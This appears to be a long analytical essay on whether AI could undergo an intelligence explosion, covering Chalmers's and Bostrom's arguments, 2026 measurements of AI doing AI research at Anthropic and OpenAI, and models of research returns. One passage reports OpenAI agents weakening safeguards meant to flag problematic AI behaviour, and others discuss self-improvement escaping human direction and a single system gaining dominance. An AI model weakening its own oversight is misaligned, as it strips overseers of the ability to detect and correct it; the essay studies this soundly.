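**Structural obstacles** prevent self-amplification. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level, humans might not be intelligent enough to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one. Chalmers would be surprised if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit. A process of small improvements might also get stuck at a design that no small change can improve. But designers can sometimes see a better, quite different design and switch to it directly, which he calls "hill-leaping".

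The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that humans can do things no ordinary computer can, and that an ordinary computer can't create a machine that goes beyond its own class. Chalmers answers that there is little reason to put humans outside the class of ordinary computers. If mice and Einstein both belong to it, the class covers an enormous range of intelligence, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top.

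**Correlation obstacles** arise if G grows but doesn't carry along anything that we care about.

**Manifestation obstacles**, or defeaters, stop systems that could create better systems from doing so. The cause may be the situation (a disaster or a shortage of resources) or motivation (nobody wants to continue, or somebody prevents it). Human inertia is mostly a manifestation obstacle. Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion, and Hutter agreed, though he didn't think it very likely.

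### Do different abilities rise together?

Several critics deny that intelligence is one quantity we can compare across systems. Thorstad lists Heylighen, the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn among them. He takes their doubts seriously but grants the concept for the sake of argument, partly because many AI researchers are willing to use it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that any measure people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replies that such a measure will at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

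The dispute resumed in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes an exchange between LeCun, a leading AI researcher, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us, giving the example that we are terrible at chess compared with computers. Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that no finite system is good at everything, but that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

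*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues in reply that people, with finite time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we don't notice the rest because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

LeCun may well be right about humans, but this wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion, because a specialist in AI research could supply G without being good at anything else. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim at systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which presumably includes designing AI.

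The harder question is whether H would come with G. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor, called g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI models. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation between 19 models.

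Some of this is progress over time, since newer models do better than older ones on everything. With the time trend removed, the factor still accounted for 77%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar figure, 75%, in a much larger sample of 156 models and ten benchmarks.

Some evidence suggests that AI models' abilities are becoming less correlated with one another. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the main factor's share of the variance in scores fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024, when developers began to build models specialized in step-by-step reasoning. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

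The number of factors also varies between studies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis that separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and a later one that fitted a single general factor. A single score can hide serious weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that averaging rewards specialization and that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

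The research group Epoch AI ranked models on each of several benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. We would expect a much larger gap if skill in one field were of little use in others. Epoch warns that samples spanning many years inflate such correlations.

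Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores would not show what causes it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations, which would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each one.

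Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the largest pattern in the scores was that some models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models showed this pattern most strongly, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on programming.

In a deep world, an AI that makes itself a better AI researcher will also become a better chemist. In a contingent world it won't, but it could still collect chemistry data and train a successor on it, as human developers do now. This is Chalmers's indirect connection, in which G brings the ability to create systems with H. It would take extra time and perhaps laboratory experiments, so a contingent world is a bigger problem for a hard takeoff than for an intelligence explosion that lasts decades.

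### What the conclusion leaves open

Chalmers's argument can't establish a hard takeoff because it doesn't specify how long a generation takes. In the example above, reaching superintelligence took 49 generations, which would be 49 years if each generation takes a year, or about a day if each takes half an hour. Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so later steps will probably take less time than the step from humans to AI+. This is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't show that the whole process would take only days.

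The argument doesn't establish a single winner either. AI₁, AI₂ and AI₃ form a line of descent, but a different company could build each of them, and many similar systems could exist at every stage. Chalmers discusses a single AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent successors. He thinks that if it is the first AI+, nothing may be able to stop the explosion, but if others come first, they might control it. He leaves open which will happen.

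Bostrom's argument also needs the premise that a system undergoing an intelligence explosion is likely to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of *Superintelligence*, lists this as a separate proposition. Someone could accept everything in Chalmers's argument and still reject this premise.

### The six premises

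Six premises cover what Chalmers's argument needs and what it leaves out.

- **Capability premise:** AI will match capable humans at the work of designing AI. This differs from the equivalence premise, which requires the overall intelligence of an average human. Most people can't design AI systems, so an AI of average human intelligence might not be able to either, while a specialist might do so without matching people at anything else.
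- **Loop premise:** such AI will in fact be used, or will act, to build better AI, which will do the same. Chalmers covers this with the words "absent defeaters".
- **Returns premise:** the gains will not fade out before AI is far above human level. The proportionality thesis would guarantee this, and most structural obstacles would prevent it.
- **Speed premise:** the rise from human level to far above it will be very short. The nearest thing in Chalmers's argument is "soon after", which allows decades.
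- **Single-system premise:** the rise will happen within one system, which leaves all others behind. Chalmers has no equivalent.
- **Impact premise:** the rise will soon bring rapid technological change in the outside world. Chalmers's requirement that G carry along H covers part of this.

The correlation objection challenges two of these premises. If only programming ability grows explosively, AI won't be far above human level in nearly all fields, so the returns premise fails. If the gains spread to many fields but not to science or engineering, the impact premise is doubtful.

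The table lists the premises each claim needs. A "route" to the broad Singularity is whatever drives the change, such as self-improving AI, a large population of AGIs that don't improve themselves, or enhanced human brains.

| Premise | Intelligence explosion | Hard takeoff (strict sense) | Singularity (broad sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Required | Required | Required on some routes |
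| Loop | Required | Required | Required on some routes |
| Returns | Required | Required | Required on some routes |
| Speed | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Single system | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Impact | Not required | Not required | Required on some routes |

An intelligence explosion requires the capability premise even if the process starts below human level. In that case, AI reaches human skill at AI design during the explosion instead of before it.

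No single premise is required on every route to the broad Singularity. Hertling's civilization of fast-thinking AGIs needs neither the loop premise nor the returns premise, and a route through enhanced human brains might not need AI at all. Every route through AI needs the impact premise. A route through enhanced brains needs a similar assumption about what the enhanced people would do with their intelligence.

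A stricter definition would change the last column. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) defines a singularity as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, which would exclude Hertling's scenario unless his AGIs became far more intelligent than people. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees superintelligence as the next step in a continuous evolution from galaxies to life to technology. By this definition he doesn't believe in a singularity, although he expects machines whose arrival many people would call one.

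A hard takeoff needs five premises to be true, and an intelligence explosion needs only three of them. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones above it in the table are true, the probability of an intelligence explosion is 0.8³, or about 51%, and the probability of a hard takeoff is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The condition that the premises above are true matters because the premises are not independent. For example, a rise that takes a day leaves rivals much less time to catch up than one that takes ten years, so the single-system premise is more plausible if the speed premise is true.

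## How much of AI research do AI systems now do themselves?

In late 2026, AI systems do a substantial part of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly on well-defined tasks that people choose and supervise. So the companies are already using AI to build better AI, as the loop premise requires. The capability premise requires AI to match capable people at the whole job of designing AI, including deciding what to try next, and the evidence for that is weaker.

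### What the companies measure

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, the company's model, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% by August. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In one case, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, so a week's work counts for more than an hour's.

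Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the 26% figure is too high if Claude overrates its own contribution. But overrating alone could hardly explain such a steep rise in six months.

Claude leads only about a quarter of the work but writes a much larger share of the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the 80% figure in June. Anthropic's securities filing in October, as Infobae reported, put the share of code contributions at over 90% for September. The share of work Claude leads is smaller because people often decide what the code should do and check that it does so.

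OpenAI measures how often its agents, AI systems that use tools such as a code editor, complete the tasks researchers give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

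Agents' success rates vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving (running finished models). OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to delegate only the tasks that agents do well, and it would understate any improvement if they started delegating harder ones.

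In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It does not do so reliably, given the 35% success rate on tasks of a working day or less. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in over half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, a more ambitious goal, by March 2028.

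### A share of the work is not a rate of progress

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took people as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to do 50% of the work, and a tenfold speedup would require 90%. Going from 90% to 99% would raise the speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold, so automating the last few tasks would add far more speed than automating the first few. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

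The calculation leaves out the help AI gives with tasks it doesn't lead, so research is faster than AI's share of the work suggests. It also doesn't account for work that people would not have bothered to do without cheap AI labour, which raises AI's share but may add little to progress. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AIs changes what work a company does.

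Counts of code have the same problem. An October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. According to Tokenfeed, when Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold, the company also thought this almost certainly overstated the true gain. In an internal survey, 130 employees estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic thought the real number was somewhat lower.

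Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out in a personal post that faster coding can raise code output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. For example, if researchers spend half their time coding and the other half on work that each piece of code requires, even instant coding will only double their output. In that case, the eightfold rise means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that people have begun putting less thought into their code.

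Surveys don't settle this question. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys in its own earlier research.

Agents' working hours are even harder to interpret. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. An agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug adds as much to these figures as one that makes a discovery in the same time. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures.

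### Has AI sped up its own development?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

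Much of the public case depends on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. As with any such index, the ratio also depends on the choice of scale.

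Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI's help. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its public index had nearly doubled once before, in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR's comparison period starts at about that time, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

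Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A similar gap had appeared in August, when Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was defensible but gave readers little idea how close the figure was to 2.

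In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' speed. A model's capabilities depend on how much compute goes into training it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. Suppose that each contributed one unit of progress a year before AI began to help. Total progress was then

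1 + 1 = 2 units a year.

If total progress doubles from 2 to 4 while compute still contributes 1, the contribution from better algorithms must triple from 1 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter about equally, so if compute for experiments stays fixed, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling algorithmic progress therefore takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

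Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates that AI has multiplied research labour by about four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar gain, about twelvefold, though such reports have the same weaknesses as the surveys.

The result is very sensitive to the initial figure. Under the same assumptions, a 1.3-fold acceleration implies about 2.6 times as much labour, while a threefold acceleration implies 25 times as much. METR said neither acceleration would surprise it. The calculation is a good reason to expect AI's effect on researchers to exceed its effect on progress, but we can't use it to determine by how much.

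### The decisions people still make

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what they wrote. The amount of text is an imperfect measure, since an important decision may take only a sentence. But OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

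METR's latest tests suggest that this division of labour reflects a weakness in the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete. In the original measurements, the horizon doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

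One likely reason AI systems are better at coding than at research judgment is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can test a program, but finding out whether a research direction is good may take months. It is therefore risky to infer good research judgment from success at coding.

But AI systems' research judgment is also improving. In an Anthropic experiment that The Next Web describes, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At OpenAI, researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about agents' research judgment, though one had "no confidence"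 that the human edge in ideas would last.

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI could not yet contribute anything highly significant to the core of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. So the capability premise was not yet true at Anthropic in October 2026, but the missing abilities were few enough that the companies' staff took the prospect seriously.

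### How to recognize a closed loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Such a system would choose the experiments as well as run them, and people would rarely step in, even on projects lasting months. Progress would no longer depend on how many people the company employs. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, as The Decoder describes it, only compute limits the pace.

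Anthropic's 26% figure doesn't measure how close AI research is to running without human direction, because people by definition still supervise the tasks that Claude "leads". The figure could reach 100% with people still approving every important decision. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly nearly complete by the end of that year. Even if the trend continues, the self-improvement loop will close only if people also stop directing the work.

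People may decide not to close the loop, so the loop premise is partly a prediction about what they will allow. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided, given how uncertain researchers are about alignment. OpenAI interrupted part of its own loop in the summer of 2026, when it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident.

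### Editing oneself or building a successor

In the classic story of a hard takeoff, a program rewrites its own code and continues as the improved version, as Chalmers's example of a Gödel machine would. At Anthropic, by contrast, Claude writes code and runs experiments, and the company uses the results to train another model. The work doesn't make the model that did it more intelligent, because its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change.

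In intermediate cases, an agent might rewrite the software around the model, such as its tools or standing instructions, without changing the weights, or it might alter the systems meant to control it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards designed to flag problematic AI behaviour. This changed the agents' surroundings but did not make them better at AI research.

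Either kind of improvement could satisfy the loop premise. Chalmers's argument requires only a series of systems in which each builds a better one, and a company's staff and models could produce that series together. The difference matters more for a hard takeoff, because a program that edits itself could in principle start its next improvement immediately, whereas a successor has to wait for a training run and, at present, for people to approve it. Rival companies can also use their own models in the same way, so a loop that runs through companies might not produce a single system far ahead of the rest.

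## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

According to the returns premise, the gains from self-improvement will not fade out before AI is far above human level. A better AI is a better researcher, so it should find the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder.

A simple equation shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. Let A be the AI's capability, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

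dA/dt = A¹⁺ᵏ.

If k = 0, the AI improves at a rate proportional to its capability, so its capability grows exponentially. An AI that is twice as capable improves more than twice as fast if k is positive, and less than twice as fast if k is negative. The table gives the results in arbitrary units of time.

| k | First doubling | Second doubling | Time to reach 1,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
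| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.94 | Infinite at t = 2 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 | Exponential growth |
| −0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 61 | Ever slower doublings, but no upper limit |

With k = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. With k = −0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, but the AI eventually passes every level, and it reaches 1,000 in about nine times as long as exponential growth would take. Diminishing returns of this kind are therefore compatible with the returns premise, but they count much more heavily against the speed premise.

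### How gains can run out

For the gains to run out, they have to shrink quickly. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain is small, however many generations follow:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Suppose the first generation of improvement raises an AI's intelligence by 10%, and each later gain is half the previous one. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with each equal to 10% divided by the number of the generation, intelligence has no upper limit but takes more than 600 generations to double. Neither case leads to an explosion. Both begin with gains of 10% and 5%, so someone who had seen only those two couldn't tell which case they were in.

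Growth can also look explosive for a long time and then level off. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to flatten at around 11 billion.

The philosopher Toby Ord grants that AI progress will probably level off too, but doesn't think this makes the models useless. He points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a growth curve may fit for only a short time and still cover a huge range of capabilities. The returns premise needs only a finite range. It would be false if progress levelled off at 1.2 times human ability but true if it levelled off at a million times, although growth would end in both cases.

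### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the two opposing effects as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If the AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets faster-than-exponential growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that doubling the AI's intelligence halves the effort needed for the next unit. In his example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

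We can reproduce these figures, to within rounding, by assuming that people keep working alongside the AI. Suppose that their effort alone would double its intelligence every 18 months, and that the AI's own effort starts out equal to theirs and grows in proportion to I. The number of months it takes to reach intelligence I is then

t = 18 × log₂(2I / (1 + I)).

For I = 2, this gives 7.5 months. As I increases, the fraction approaches 2, its logarithm approaches 1, and t approaches 18 months. All growth beyond a thousandfold increase happens in the last 19 hours. If the AI starts at human level, even this is not a hard takeoff in the strict sense, because most of the 18 months pass before intelligence has risen tenfold.

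Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinity would really occur. He also shows that a quantity can grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite in finite time. For example, if dA/dt = A log A and A starts at 2, then A is about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it stays finite at every later time. Economists' models usually leave out such cases because they assume the growth rate depends on a power of A.

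Whether the curve reaches infinity also depends on the generation time, which is how long the AI takes to complete the feedback loop once. If every generation takes a year, only ten generations fit into a decade, and A stays finite however large the gains are. Ord concludes that a true mathematical singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, as it does in Solomonoff's speed explosion. But an AI could become superintelligent in a few large steps, so an intelligence explosion doesn't require a mathematical singularity.

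### Do good ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are too ambitious. He argues that such extraordinary growth claims need extraordinary evidence, and that progress is likely to meet several obstacles. One is that good ideas get harder to find, as in a fishing pond where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest live deeper and are warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

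Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this problem, because the remaining ideas are themselves difficult. Thorstad grants that AI would be better at mastering a large body of knowledge, which is part of what slows human researchers down.

He makes a similar objection to Chalmers's example of Turing, which comes from the beginning of computing, when people had not yet made the easy discoveries. One example from that period can't show that improvements in intelligence will keep producing proportionate improvements over many generations.

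Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For instance, the first emulation of a human brain might be easy to speed up, or an AI might improve by reading the whole Library of Congress or running on more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue all the way to superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might be enough. Thorstad replies that this is possible, but that Bostrom offers no evidence that it is likely.

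### The lesson of Moore's law

Bostrom makes a more precise argument from history. He supposes that computer systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If constant effort produces exponential growth, each additional unit of capacity must take less effort than the one before, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

Thorstad rejects both parts of the assumption. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. The effort was not constant either. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind each doubling increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

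This conclusion is too strong for hardware. Capacity that doubles every two years for 43 years doubles about 21 times, a roughly three-millionfold increase. Effort grew eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings, so capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. The effort per doubling rose, as Thorstad says, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of capacity, which fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If chips had been able to do their own research, and a chip twice as good had done twice as much of it, progress would have accelerated.

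Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, because the outcome also depends on how much each improvement adds to the supply of research. In the past, better chips did little to increase the number of chip researchers. AI could be different, because more efficient AI software lets the same computers do more AI research.

Thorstad's other objection, that intelligence doesn't grow in step with hardware, is harder to answer. He cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power people used had grown exponentially but performance had improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves like this, even a linear rise in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power.

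But for games, this result depends on the scale. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a player whose rating rises linearly is improving those odds exponentially. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and said nobody had. METR's time horizons, first published a year after his article, are now an obvious candidate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizons initially doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three since 2024. This meets the challenge as he stated it, but it doesn't show that returns are constant, because AI companies were also spending far more on research and computing power over the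 same period.

### Does computational complexity prevent an explosion?

The science fiction writer and technologist Ramez Naam makes a more theoretical version of this objection. He draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. For many interesting problems, the work grows much faster than the size of the problem, and Naam expects designing a mind to be one of them. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's example, in which the difficulty of designing intelligence grows with the square of the intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

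The 70% comes from the square root of 2, which is about 1.41, or 70% of 2. Gwern objects that the result makes no sense, since the AI could design something 100% as intelligent as itself just by copying itself.

The example also seems to contradict its own starting point. If a team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2, an AI with twice the team's ability should be able to build one √2 times better than that, or about 2.83. In a follow-up post, Naam uses a model that does start with an entity of intelligence 1 creating one of intelligence 2. With quadratic difficulty and a fixed amount of time for each generation, the sequence is

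1 → 2 → 2.83 → 3.36 → 3.67 → …

and approaches 4. So there is still no runaway growth, which is Naam's main point, but intelligence rises to almost four times the original level.

The limit of 4 depends on each AI starting from scratch with the same amount of time as its predecessor. Suppose instead that the work accumulates. If reaching intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, and the AI works at a rate proportional to I, then I grows linearly. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but I has no upper limit. Gwern similarly criticizes Naam for holding resources fixed, when an AI could acquire more computers as well as use its existing ones better.

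Most of Gwern's reply is about the difficulty of applying complexity theory to real life. Many of the theory's results describe the worst case, or the difficulty of finding an exact answer when an approximate one would do. The travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

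Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern calculates that Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, would have scored about 94% against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have won a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each additional neuron probably brought a smaller benefit than the last, the consequences for the rest of the planet were enormous.

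These examples refute the claim that complexity theory makes a powerful AI impossible, but they don't show that the returns to AI research will be high enough for an intelligence explosion. A program could be unbeatable at chess without being able to write a better chess program.

Gwern also warns that some hardness results rest on unproved conjectures, which could be false. But Naam's argument doesn't depend on any of them. It assumes only that the difficulty of designing a mind is quadratic, and nobody has proved how hard that task is.

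Thorstad also suggests that, after decades of work, algorithms might already be close to the best achievable performance. We don't know how much the algorithms for training AI can still be improved.

### Chain reactions and human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence an AI gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron caused an average of 1.0006 further neutrons, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If that average had been below 1, the reaction would have died out.

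Yudkowsky describes three possible results for AI:

- **Fizzle.** Returns are logarithmic. Using natural logarithms, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains about 6.9, and reinvesting those raises its next gain only to 6.91. AI does not replace most skilled human labour, and life goes on much as before.
- **Combustion.** Returns are slightly better than break-even, as they have been for the world economy. AI speeds up economic growth, but no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress.
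- **Explosion.** Returns are well above break-even, and an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without first building new chip factories.

Yudkowsky defends the intelligence explosion by arguing from human evolution that intelligence doesn't get drastically harder to improve. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Since then, people have used the gains from agriculture, science and computing to make further advances, but they haven't been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent of both, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much faster than ours.

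The argument is some evidence against a fizzle, because it suggests that difficulty did not rise steeply just below the human level. It provides little evidence about difficulty above that level. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, which would hide a rise in difficulty. And a change that was easy for evolution may be hard for an engineer, or the reverse. Yudkowsky calls this summary of evolution incredibly oversimplified and presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

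### Measuring the returns to AI software research

Economists have since tried to measure these returns. They start from a model of research by Charles Jones, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is less than 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

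To apply this to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives growth proportional to A^(1+λ−β), which is the simple model from the start of the section with k = λ − β.

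The usual summary is the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. An r of 2 means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency twice. If r is above 1, k is positive and progress accelerates, while an r below 1 means progress slows down. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". This fizzle is milder than Yudkowsky's because growth continues, though at a falling rate.

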